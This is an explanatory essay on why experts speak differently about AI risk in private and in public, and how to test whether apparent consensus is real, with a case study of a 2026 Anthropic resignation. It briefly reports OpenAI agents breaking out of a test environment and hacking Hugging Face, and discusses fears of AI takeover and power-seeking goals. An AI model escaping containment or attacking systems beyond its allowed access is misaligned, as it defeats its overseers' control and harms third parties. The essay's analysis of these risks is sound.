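# How private deliberation changes what experts will say about AI risk

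## Why experts speak differently in private, and how to test whether their agreement is real

Researchers, executives and policy specialists who work on artificial intelligence talk about its dangers quite differently in interviews and articles under their own names, in anonymous surveys, and in private meetings with colleagues they trust. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offered its readers "what those building the technologies say privately — and, in more careful ways, publicly". According to The Washington Times (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press to sound sensible, and that he hears the same people express fear in private.

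Participants in closed meetings sometimes report that nearly everyone in the room agreed. There are two possible explanations. The experts may have agreed all along, and privacy let them admit it. Or the meeting itself may have produced the agreement, through the guest list or the wish to fit in, and it would disappear within a week. A legislator needs to know which explanation is right to decide how much weight to give the report.

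### Closed sessions and the Chatham House Rule

A closed session is a meeting where the organisers choose who attends and participants do not publish remarks under the speakers' names. Many such meetings run under the Chatham House Rule. Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a London research institute that grew out of the 1919 Paris Peace Conference. It formally adopted the Rule in 1927, according to Chatham House's *Our history*, and revised it in 1992 and 2002.

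Under the current Chatham House Rule, which any group may adopt, participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal who spoke, whom the speaker works for, or who else took part. Under the previous version (Chatham House, 2001), they also could not mention that they had received the information at a meeting of the institute. Without that clause, a participant can now write "at a closed meeting in London last week, several people argued that...", which tells readers more but also makes the speakers easier to trace.

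Chatham House's *Code of conduct* places the Rule between speaking on the record, where anyone may quote a speaker by name, and speaking off the record, where nobody may publish the information at all. The institute uses the Rule for only a small proportion of its own meetings, when participants might otherwise feel constrained, for instance by loyalty to a government, a party or an employer. According to the 2001 explanation, the Rule lets people voice views that their organisations may not share, and they relax when they need not worry about their reputation. Chatham House can expel a member who breaks the Rule, but some other organisations that use it have no sanctions, and there it works only so far as participants feel morally bound by it.

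People who attend events under the Chatham House Rule do not always know what they have agreed to. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher who had attended several of these events, complained in *On the Chatham House Rule* that many of the participants he asked did not realise the Rule covers the list of attendees. He admitted to breaking that part many times himself, once by forwarding his wife a logistics email with every participant's address on it. He proposed keeping attendance secret only for people who ask for it.

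*The Chatham House Rule Should be the Exception* (Dutton, 2018) objects that the Rule prevents people from going back to a named speaker to authenticate a remark and ask follow-up questions. That restriction is reasonable when an official could not otherwise speak, but Dutton complained that organisers often invoke the Rule out of habit or to make a meeting seem important, and that participants often misread it as a ban on passing on anything at all.

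The Rule makes a report that experts agreed harder to check than a report of a single fact. Suppose a participant writes afterwards that most of the senior researchers present put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. A reader cannot ask those researchers whether they said it or meant it. Nor can the reader find out how many people kept quiet, or whether half the room worked for the same organisation. Events can eventually show whether a leaked fact about, say, a planned product was true, but only the people in the room could confirm that the experts agreed, and the Rule keeps their names secret.

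### Hiding a view, and misjudging everyone else's

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the usual term for the gap between private and public speech, preference falsification, in a 1987 article and worked out its consequences in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reproduces the definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. Kuran distinguishes falsification from self-censorship, which only withholds information. Someone who falsifies a preference performs a view they don't hold, and usually has to supply arguments for it. In his account, the pressure against expressing a view weakens as more people openly hold it, so one person's candour can make it easier for the next person to be candid, in a chain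 known as a preference cascade.

In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence*, Kuran defined preference falsification as misrepresenting one's wants because of perceived social pressures. A probability of catastrophe is a belief rather than a want, and Kuran has a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misstating what one knows. Here "preference falsification" covers both, because they occur together in the AI debate. For example, a researcher who wants to be seen opposing a pause in AI development will find it awkward to announce a 30% chance of disaster.

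Experimental evidence indicates that there is a gap between private and public statements and that it leaves listeners less informed. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared the views on sensitive social and political matters that college students reported in private and in public, and found that concern for their image made the two differ. Orlando reports in *Political opinions under pressure* that public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for AI researchers, who are older, better informed about their subject and under different pressures. But the gap can be measured among them in the same way, by asking comparable people the same question with and without an audience.

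*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) presents an economic model of why even an honest expert might shade the truth. In the model, an adviser reports to a listener who does not know whether the adviser is trustworthy or biased. Suppose a minister hears from an AI researcher who may be a careful scientist or a zealot who would forecast doom whatever the evidence. The researcher is in fact careful, and has just seen worrying results. If she reports them, the minister will think it more likely that she is a zealot, and will discount her advice next year, when the stakes may be higher. She therefore tones the report down, even if she isn't vain, because she wants people to keep listening to her. If next year matters enough to her, her report will not depend on what she saw, and the minister will learn nothing from it.

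By the same logic, a careful scientist who could be mistaken for an industry apologist has a reason to sound more worried than she is. Experts speaking in private also have an audience to consider, so their private statements are not automatically more sincere than their public ones. At a meeting full of people who have devoted their careers to preventing extinction, an attendee who puts the risk at 0.1% may lose standing that she would keep at an ordinary machine-learning conference.

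*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) defines pluralistic ignorance as a situation in which members of a group systematically misjudge their peers' attitudes, feelings and private behaviour. Miller gives the early example of a survey of American students that the psychologist Daniel Katz published in 1931. Most white fraternity members told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but most kept voting to exclude them. Those who had no objection wrongly believed that they were outnumbered.

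Miller distinguishes two settings in which this arises, and closed sessions don't fit neatly into either. In a large, scattered group, people cannot see what most of the others think, so they judge by the most visible members, who tend to be the most extreme. For instance, prison guards and prisoners with hardline views were more likely to present themselves as spokesmen, so the others overestimated how hardline their own side was. AI researchers may be in a similar position. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices". A frank meeting could correct any false impression this gives researchers of their colleagues' views.

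In a small group that meets face to face, the error comes instead from misreading other people's silence. Students who are lost in a lecture notice that no one else has raised a hand and conclude that everyone else understands. The psychologist Irving Janis described an "illusion of unanimity" in close-knit groups of competent people, each of whom privately doubts a decision and takes the others' silence for agreement. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes company directors who kept their doubts to themselves, so their firms stuck with failing strategies for longer than the directors individually thought wise. A closed session on AI risk can therefore correct the first kind of misjudgement and cause this second kind.

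### What it costs to sound alarmed, or calm

One fairly concrete source of these pressures on AI experts is their employer. Anthropic is now a public company, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports an acrimonious split between it and the AI safety movement that helped create it. An employee who sounds alarmed embarrasses a company in which colleagues may hold shares, but sounding relaxed can seem like taking the company's side against old friends.

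Legal risk can also make employees more careful about what they say in public. Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, which include "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Once a company has told investors about a risk of extinction, lawyers could use a senior employee's statement in a lawsuit if it describes the risk as noticeably higher or lower. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made roughly this argument about Coxon's resignation note, which Duprey (2026), in *Chamath Palihapitiya*, presented as a loaded question for the US securities regulator about the company's then-confidential filing. This is an investor's opinion and no court has endorsed it, but the possibility of a lawsuit can be enough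 to make employees more cautious.

Peers also punish experts for sounding either too alarmed or too calm. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a large survey that asked about human extinction and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such "vague, hyped-up notions" serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. A younger researcher who reads that exchange learns that some senior colleagues will disapprove of a high estimate of the risk. Among people who work on AI safety full time, the same researcher would instead have to explain a very low estimate.

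Press coverage can cause public alarm over an estimate that researchers consider routine. Researchers had shared figures for "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, for years before September 2026. Then millions of people saw figures of 10% and 20% at the same time, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the result as an online panic. An expert quoted as being calm about AI risk could look foolish later if an accident happens.

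Funders' influence on what experts say is harder to establish. A foundation that pays for work on extinction risk probably has less reason to renew the grant of someone who now thinks the risk is negligible, and a company that pays for university research would probably rather not see its products compared to nuclear weapons. These incentives are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than an observed change in what grantees say.

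Experts can face pressure to sound either more or less worried about AI risk in public than they are, so privacy should make some sound more worried and others less, depending on whom they normally have to please. If everyone in a mixed group moves in the same direction during a closed session, candour alone is a poor explanation.

### Four ways a room can come to agree

Disclosure is the simplest explanation of agreement in a closed session. People say more of what they already believed, without changing their minds. In persuasion, people change their beliefs because of evidence or arguments they heard in the discussion. In conformity, they move towards the group because of its approval or its size, without any new evidence or argument. Selection can produce agreement without anyone changing position, because the agreement comes from who was invited, who turned up, or who answered the questionnaire.

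These can all happen in one meeting, and participants often can't tell them apart. Someone who came round to the majority view over dinner will probably remember being persuaded, so distinguishing these processes requires measurements rather than anyone's account of the meeting.

In a hypothetical group of eight experts, three say publicly that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%. After a day in a closed session, seven say so, and the organisers announce a striking consensus.

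First, all eight have to be answering the same question. In a study Axios cited in July 2026, the researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. An expert who reserves the word for human extinction could give a far lower estimate than a colleague who uses that definition, even if they agree on every fact. If the eight agree on the word "catastrophe" without defining it, they may have agreed only on the wording.

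Suppose the organisers ran an anonymous survey the week before the session. If seven of the eight already gave 10% or more, the session changed nobody's mind. Four people held the view without saying it in public, and privacy let them disclose it. If only three gave 10% or more, the public statements were honest and something in the session changed four people's answers.

Suppose three experts put the risk from AI at 10% or more in an anonymous survey before a session, and seven do so in front of the group. A second anonymous survey after the session helps to show whether the four who moved changed their beliefs or conformed. If seven still give 10% or more, all four have apparently changed their beliefs. If only four do, one of them changed his mind and the other three went along with the group, so conformity accounts for most of the rise from three to seven.

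Conformity can change what people privately believe as well as what they say. The Behavioral Scientist's *Pluralistic ignorance* summarises a study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who found that university students believed they were more uncomfortable with campus drinking than their peers were. Over a semester, the male students' own attitudes moved towards the norm they perceived, but the female students' did not. An expert who has adopted a group's view in this way will repeat it in an anonymous survey, so the survey can't distinguish conformity from persuasion. Asking experts again some weeks later helps a little, as does asking which piece of evidence changed their minds.

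Counting the experts whose estimates reach a threshold can exaggerate how much a private session changed their views. Suppose eight experts privately estimate the risk at 1%, 7%, 7%, 8%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 20% before a day-long session, and at 1%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 25% afterward. The number at 10% or above rises from three to seven, but the median estimate rises only from 8% to 11%. Most of these experts were already fairly worried, and the session made them slightly more so.

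To test whether the evidence raised the first group's estimate, the organisers give the same briefing and the same amount of time to eight other experts who start from the opposite leaning, with a median of 2%. If the evidence caused the rise, this group's median should rise too, perhaps to 4%. If it drops to 1%, each group has moved further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. This can happen even when everyone is sincere. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people think of also lean that way, and each member may be honestly persuaded by a lopsided sample of them. The resulting agreement is still artificial, because inviting different experts would have produced the reverse.

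Experts at a private meeting may also agree because of who was invited or who accepted. Suppose the organisers drew up a pool of 40 qualified people and eight came. As in the earlier example, a survey before the meeting found that seven of the eight put the risk at 10% or more. An anonymous survey of the whole pool finds only 12 of the 40 at that level. If the eight had been drawn at random, the chance of getting seven or more such people would be about 1 in 3,400. The participants did disclose what they believed, but their agreement doesn't show what the field believes, because the invitations or acceptances favoured people who already held that view. If 28 of the 40 held it, a random draw would produce at least seven about 23% of the time, and the result would give little reason to suspect selection.

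This kind of selection can happen without manipulation, because people who think a risk is serious are more willing to give up a weekend to discuss it.

### The test

The example reduces to four questions that one can put to any case in which experts appear to agree:

1. Did the participants already hold the view, according to anonymous answers collected before the discussion?
2. Do they still hold it in anonymous answers afterwards?
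3. Does a group that starts from the opposite leaning, and gets the same evidence, move in the same direction?
4. Do the participants resemble the pool from which they came?

The first question shows whether a session revealed existing agreement or created it. Created agreement can still have value, since discussion is meant to change people's minds with good evidence. The other three questions separate real consensus, which also shows up in anonymous answers and does not depend on who was in the room, from artificial convergence, which comes from conformity, selection, one-sided discussion or vague drafting. A "no" to the second question almost rules out real consensus. A "no" to the fourth is less serious, because the participants may be sincere and the mistake is to assume they speak for everyone else.

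Real cases rarely come with all four answers, and the missing ones should not be filled in by guesswork. If nobody asked the participants for their views beforehand, even a candid write-up cannot show whether they disclosed a view they already held or acquired a new one. Confidentiality is a poor reason for leaving this gap. The Chatham House Rule protects names and affiliations but lets participants use everything else they hear, so organisers could poll the room anonymously before and after the meeting and publish the totals beside those for everyone invited. This would break no promise to anyone, provided the groups were large enough that nobody could identify a lone dissenter.

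## An Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 and what his colleagues then said

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building it believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, dates the post to Monday, but PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* date it to Tuesday.

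Coxon claimed that senior people soften their phrasing for the press but express fear in private. This is hard to verify without a public and a private statement by the same person on the same question. Coxon named nobody and provided no such statements.

He also distinguished between the two companies more than his most quoted sentence suggests. Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were stuck in a race to get there first. If that is right, many of "the people building AI" don't hold the belief very firmly. He told Axios' *Scoop* the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would force it to start cutting corners.

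### The replies

Evan Hubinger answered the same night. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one.

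Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, posted a longer statement in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise develop it first. He gave no probability for such an outcome. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

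Better-known people joined in on Wednesday. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its nonprofit that day, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote that she too thought the industry needed to slow down. By the end of the week, the news site Zeteo had collected nine such statements, including Coxon's, from current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and asked them, "what took you all so long?"

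Some people disagreed in public. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference on Thursday that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. The computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that language models are too uneven in their abilities to become superintelligent on their own. He thought the danger came from one narrow kind of product, agents that run unsupervised for days with access to hacking tools, and that the companies could stop building these tomorrow with almost no loss of revenue. He guessed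 that a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation kept them going.

Newport thought that Hubinger and Marks were wrong, and that their employers' ideology had contributed to their mistake. He was not accusing anyone of lying.

### Ten researchers and their thresholds

Kuran's preference cascade, in which each person who speaks candidly makes it easier for the next to do so, may answer Zeteo's question. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the arithmetic behind it in 1978, using the example of a crowd on the edge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be speaking before that person will join them. Two people equally worried about AI can have very different thresholds if one has a mortgage and a nervous manager and the other has a professorship.

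Ten researchers could all privately put the chance of extinction at 10% but differ in how many others must speak before they will. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the researcher with threshold 0 speaks unprompted, which is enough for the researcher with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, only the first researcher speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. A reporter would find ten worried researchers in the first group but only one in the second, who would seem eccentric, although everyone in both groups holds the same private belief.

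One more speaker would also be enough to make the quiet group speak out like the loud one. Suppose an eleventh researcher resigns and speaks out regardless of what anyone else does. There are now two speakers, so the two researchers with thresholds of 2 join them. That makes four, and the remaining seven follow.

The model explains why a junior employee's post could matter more than a famous scientist's. It is also rather too flexible, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and almost any outcome fits some set of them. Calling the September statements a preference cascade would require showing that the speakers already held the view, had been keeping it from the public, and spoke up because others had.

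The same burst of posts can have other causes. A frightening event can alarm many people at once, so that they speak up without influencing each other. One such event occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People can also adopt a belief because many others seem to hold it. Lichtenberg raises this possibility through the "availability cascade", a term from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. But people who adopt a belief this way are not revealing a view they already held, and their agreement adds little to the evidence.

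### The July letter

That summer, 1,171 employees of the same companies had already asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

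John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is stronger than widespread knowledge. Everyone in a laboratory may think the race is too fast while supposing that the others are comfortable with it. Once a list of names is public, everyone knows that the others are uneasy, and knows that the others know it too. In Granovetter's terms, an employee who would speak only in the company of 500 others could count the names in August, when in June she could not have told whether she had enough company.

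The letter also made it safer to speak because senior leaders had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An employee takes little risk by agreeing with the boss. That safety could encourage hesitant believers to come forward, but it could also lead people with no strong opinion to sign, and the signatures alone can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

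The joint statement did not mention extinction, and a person who puts that risk at 0.5% could sensibly want the option of slowing down, so its 1,171 signatories were not necessarily predicting doom. Some went much further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". He published this under his own name and job title weeks before Coxon resigned, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

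Marks had also signed, and in September he linked to the letter as evidence that many staff "desperately want to slow down". His public position had therefore moved one step, from asking for tools to slow AI to saying why he wanted them. News reports that month gave higher signature totals, more than 1,300 in Nolan's and roughly 1,400 in The Next Web's. Late signatures would be consistent with a cascade, but the totals can't be used to tell whether the early signers encouraged the late ones or the summer's hacking incidents alarmed them.

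### What the speakers had already said in public

Hubinger's reply was the most quoted, but he had hidden very little before it. In November 2025 he had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a long essay adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff about a month earlier. He thought current models were mostly well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* nevertheless presented his reply as the first time anyone senior had given the honest version of Anthropic's record in his own words.

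In the essay, Hubinger listed three ways in which training might produce an AI with harmful goals, and gave the odds he had assigned in early 2024 to each becoming a catastrophic problem. He had put them at 5 to 10% for pretraining alone, 10 to 15% for later training that brings out a hostile persona, and 20 to 25% for training on long tasks that reward gathering resources and power. By late 2025 he had cut the estimate for pretraining to between 1 and 5%, and he still found training on long tasks the most concerning.

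He set no date for these odds, and "catastrophic" covers more than the death of everyone, so they are not estimates of extinction within a decade. But his 2024 odds already implied a danger of at least 20%, because the chance that at least one of three things goes wrong can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. A reader of the essay would not have been startled by "above 10%" ten months later. The new elements in September were the phrase "kill all humans", the blunt admission that Anthropic lacked a plan, and the word "we".

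The essay also offers the closest comparison in this episode between private and public statements, since one author wrote both versions a few weeks apart. Outsiders can't see what he cut, but he kept the probabilities and the worry, which a nervous company would presumably have wanted removed. He thanked Marks, Benton and Drake Thomas, among other colleagues, for discussions and comments, and all three spoke up in September. They may not have agreed with him, but they clearly knew what he thought.

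Others at Anthropic had been similarly open. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the central problem was unsolved "to this day". Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which Axios reported alongside Hinton's published range of 10 to 20% and Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* traces the belief back to papers that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing by 2008.

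Christiano said that recent progress had changed his view of how soon an AI takeover might happen. He had been publishing guesses about the odds of one since at least 2023, so he wasn't finally admitting what he had always thought. Goedecke describes him as the main proponent of a "slow takeoff", in which AI improves gradually enough for people to adjust. If events have now led him to fear a rapid loss of control, that is arguably more informative than if he had admitted to a fear he had long kept private.

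So the most senior speakers' audience changed much more than their candour did. Coxon's remark about phrasing still holds, in a weaker form. Amodei's 25% caused much less alarm than Hubinger's 10%, perhaps because the two men described different outcomes. A reader can take Amodei's "really, really badly" to mean a depression or a war, but can't read Hubinger's "kill all humans" that way. Executives who speak as Amodei did give an honest number but leave the public to guess which outcome they mean.

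The evidence for a real cascade is stronger among less famous people. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wondered in a post quoted by Zeteo whether it would get him into more trouble, which suggests he saw a risk in speaking and spoke anyway. Marks, Steele and Anthropic's Anna Wang all took care to write in a personal capacity. Employers sometimes see such statements before they are published. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, his 2025 announcement, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disclosed that he had shown a draft to Anthropic's communications staff, while stressing that he spoke only for himself. People who replied to Coxon within hours had less opportunity to do this.

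It is therefore plausible that Coxon's resignation led junior and mid-level staff to speak out one after another, and that their superiors' earlier statements made it safer to do so. But nobody has shown that these people had kept quiet before, or that they would have stayed quiet if Coxon hadn't resigned.

### Why this warning reached so many people

Researchers had resigned over safety before. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and 6.1 million people saw the post. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's September post passed 150 million views the same week. Lichtenberg, who compiled the earlier figures, doubts that the argument had improved and points to the public's mood to explain the larger audience. Opposition to data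 centres had hardened since the spring, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity prices.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, gives a similar account with more detail about the publicity. He wrote that people had tried for years to draw attention to AI risk with little success, but the hacking incidents and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had made the public more receptive. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspected that Coxon had told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to amplify the post, which Lambert considers normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, another prominent critic of the AI companies, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, perhaps by coincidence. Lambert saw opportunism but no conspiracy, because nobody involved knew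 how far the post would spread.

Lambert mentions that some of the established researchers who supported Coxon knew him and knew that he intended to resign. This matters for the cascade because people who have agreed beforehand to back a friend are not being emboldened one at a time by the growing number of speakers. They may be sincere, but their posts should count as closer to one event than to several independent ones.

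Many people suspected marketing, reasoning that a product that could end the world must be worth a great deal, and that perhaps only the incumbents could be trusted to make it. Axios found that readers widely took Hubinger's post, published weeks before a share sale that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for either a communications blunder or a deliberate attempt to stoke fear. Coxon had denied in his first post that it was a stunt. He then told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, that employees must stay six before any equity vests, and that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

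That is a good answer for Coxon and Anthropic, but an incomplete one, because he still held equity in OpenAI. It also doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs. The better evidence for them is what they chose to say. A company preparing to sell shares would not normally want its head of alignment to announce that it has no plan for controlling its main product. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, responded by demanding that Anthropic pause the offering until someone had investigated the claims.

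Goedecke argues that people who have described the same fear for two decades, since AI was science fiction, should be treated as sincere. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an article by a freelance journalist, concludes that the founders of AI companies are sincere too, based on their private conversations and old statements. It adds that the industry fought California's 2024 AI safety bill, which would be surprising if the warnings were meant to bring in regulation. The marketing theory is a weak explanation of what these people believe, though it may better explain which sincere beliefs a company lets its staff publish.

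A different complaint was that Coxon had revealed nothing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or specific incidents that a regulator could act on. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told readers that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had disclosed no non-public information about its practices. The complaint is fair, and it limits what anyone can learn from the post about Anthropic's conduct. But Forlini also noticed that vagueness might help other people to speak, since a colleague who wants to agree doesn't have to produce documents either. In the threshold model, Coxon's vagueness lowers everyone's threshold for speaking, but it also leaves readers with many statements of belief and very few reasons for them.

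### The people who did not reply

Someone who agrees with a former colleague's viral post has an obvious reason to reply, while someone who finds it overwrought will usually just go back to work. Even a modest difference in how often each group replies can make agreement look much more common than it is. Suppose that 1,000 researchers see the post and 300 of them agree with it. If 3% of those who agree and 0.3% of those who disagree respond publicly, there will be nine posts in favour and about two against. A reader would see more than 80% agreement in a group where only 30% agree.

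Those response rates are invented, but Zeteo's list also has nine people on it, and the companies employ thousands. Lambert, who knows many people in the field, believed that a substantial group of frontier lab employees sincerely share Coxon's views, but he was not sure that they were a majority. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim. When Hubinger says "we" and Marks says "AI developers believe," they are describing their colleagues, but both work on safety, and safety researchers presumably hear more worry from coworkers than salespeople do.

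The same problem affects Marks's claim about seniority, which would be important if true. Senior employees see unreleased models and internal plans, so their concern might reflect better information, but it might also reflect who became senior. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in large part over safety, and early recruits tended to share that worry, while later recruits had more ordinary reasons to want a job at a fast-growing company. In that case, concern would rise with rank even if nobody had learned anything alarming as they were promoted. Marks gave no figures. Anthropic could settle the matter with an anonymous staff survey broken down by grade and year of joining.

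All the named sceptics worked outside the frontier companies. Lambert thinks the insiders' surroundings explain part of the difference between the two groups. He described people at the labs, Anthropic above all, as operating with "a religious energy", and argued that living among colleagues who think alike will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. The insiders could answer that they have repeatedly been right about AI when outsiders were wrong. Lambert accepts this, but doesn't think it guarantees that their next forecast will be right. Better information and a shared bubble would both make insiders more worried than outsiders, so it is impossible to tell from the September posts which explains the difference.

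This episode partly answers only the first of the test's four questions. Signed publications show that Hubinger and several others held their views before September, but no one polled them anonymously before or after the resignation. No comparable group with the opposite leaning went through the same week, and the people who replied were self-selected.

### Other glimpses of what insiders say in private

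Axios reported in July 2026 that it had been asking AI leaders in private which risk worries them most, and that almost all named a deadly engineered pathogen, which a terrorist or a hostile state might design with AI's help. This looks like the private consensus that Coxon described, but it differs in two ways. The leaders fear a human using AI as a weapon, whereas Coxon and Hubinger fear AI that escapes human control. The leaders had also raised their concern publicly a month earlier, when Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed an open letter on AI-derived bioweapons.

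People who agree on which danger is worst can still disagree completely about how likely it is, which limits what the question can reveal. Axios itself called the pathogen a plausible scenario rather than a likely one. Executives may also adjust their answers for a journalist, even off the record. A bioweapon is a respectable thing for an executive to worry about, so a chief executive who is privately very worried about rogue superintelligence might still say "pathogen" to a reporter.

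Axios also reported in September that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded "increasingly spooked" in conversations with its reporters over months. If that impression is accurate, the insiders' beliefs were changing over the summer, and the September posts partly reflected new concern about AI, not just a greater willingness to voice existing concern.

Anthropic's share prospectus refers to "existential risks to humanity", which sounds less soothing than a press interview. In September, Nolan had expected such a warning because US law requires companies to disclose material risks before they sell shares. But lawyers write that part of a prospectus to protect the company from investors who might later complain that nobody warned them, so they have good reason to include remote dangers along with likely ones. The warning shows that Anthropic thought it unwise to leave extinction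 out, but it gives no probability. A board that put the risk at 0.1% could have approved the same words as one that put it at 25%.

Private emails are better evidence because their writers did not expect the public to read them. An email from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, came to light through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In it, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Eleven years later, Marks publicly gave much the same explanation for why developers continue despite the danger. The email is evidence that this reasoning was sincere, at least in 2015, but it does not show how large Altman thought the danger was.

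Musk seems to have argued the same things in private as in public. According to an account reproduced in the newsletter Obsolete, in a private conversation he gave Mark Zuckerberg and his Facebook colleagues the same warnings he gave on television and Twitter. Even there, his listeners could not tell whether he really believed what he was saying.

Experts sometimes give actual figures when they are anonymous. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an alignment researcher at a major AI company, who is also an associate professor, gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it would permanently disempower humanity. Disempowerment is the broader outcome, and the two must overlap because the figures add up to more than 100%. Someone with those beliefs could honestly tell one journalist 25% and another 85%.

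## What AI researchers say in anonymous surveys

People who answered Coxon's post had to use their own names, and only those who felt strongly had much reason to answer. An anonymous survey should help with both problems, because the organisers decide whom to ask and a worried researcher can answer without a manager finding out. If most researchers are privately alarmed, surveys should show it.

Some staff at AI companies value anonymity. On 28 July 2026, the list of signatories to the letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, even though senior leaders were on the list.

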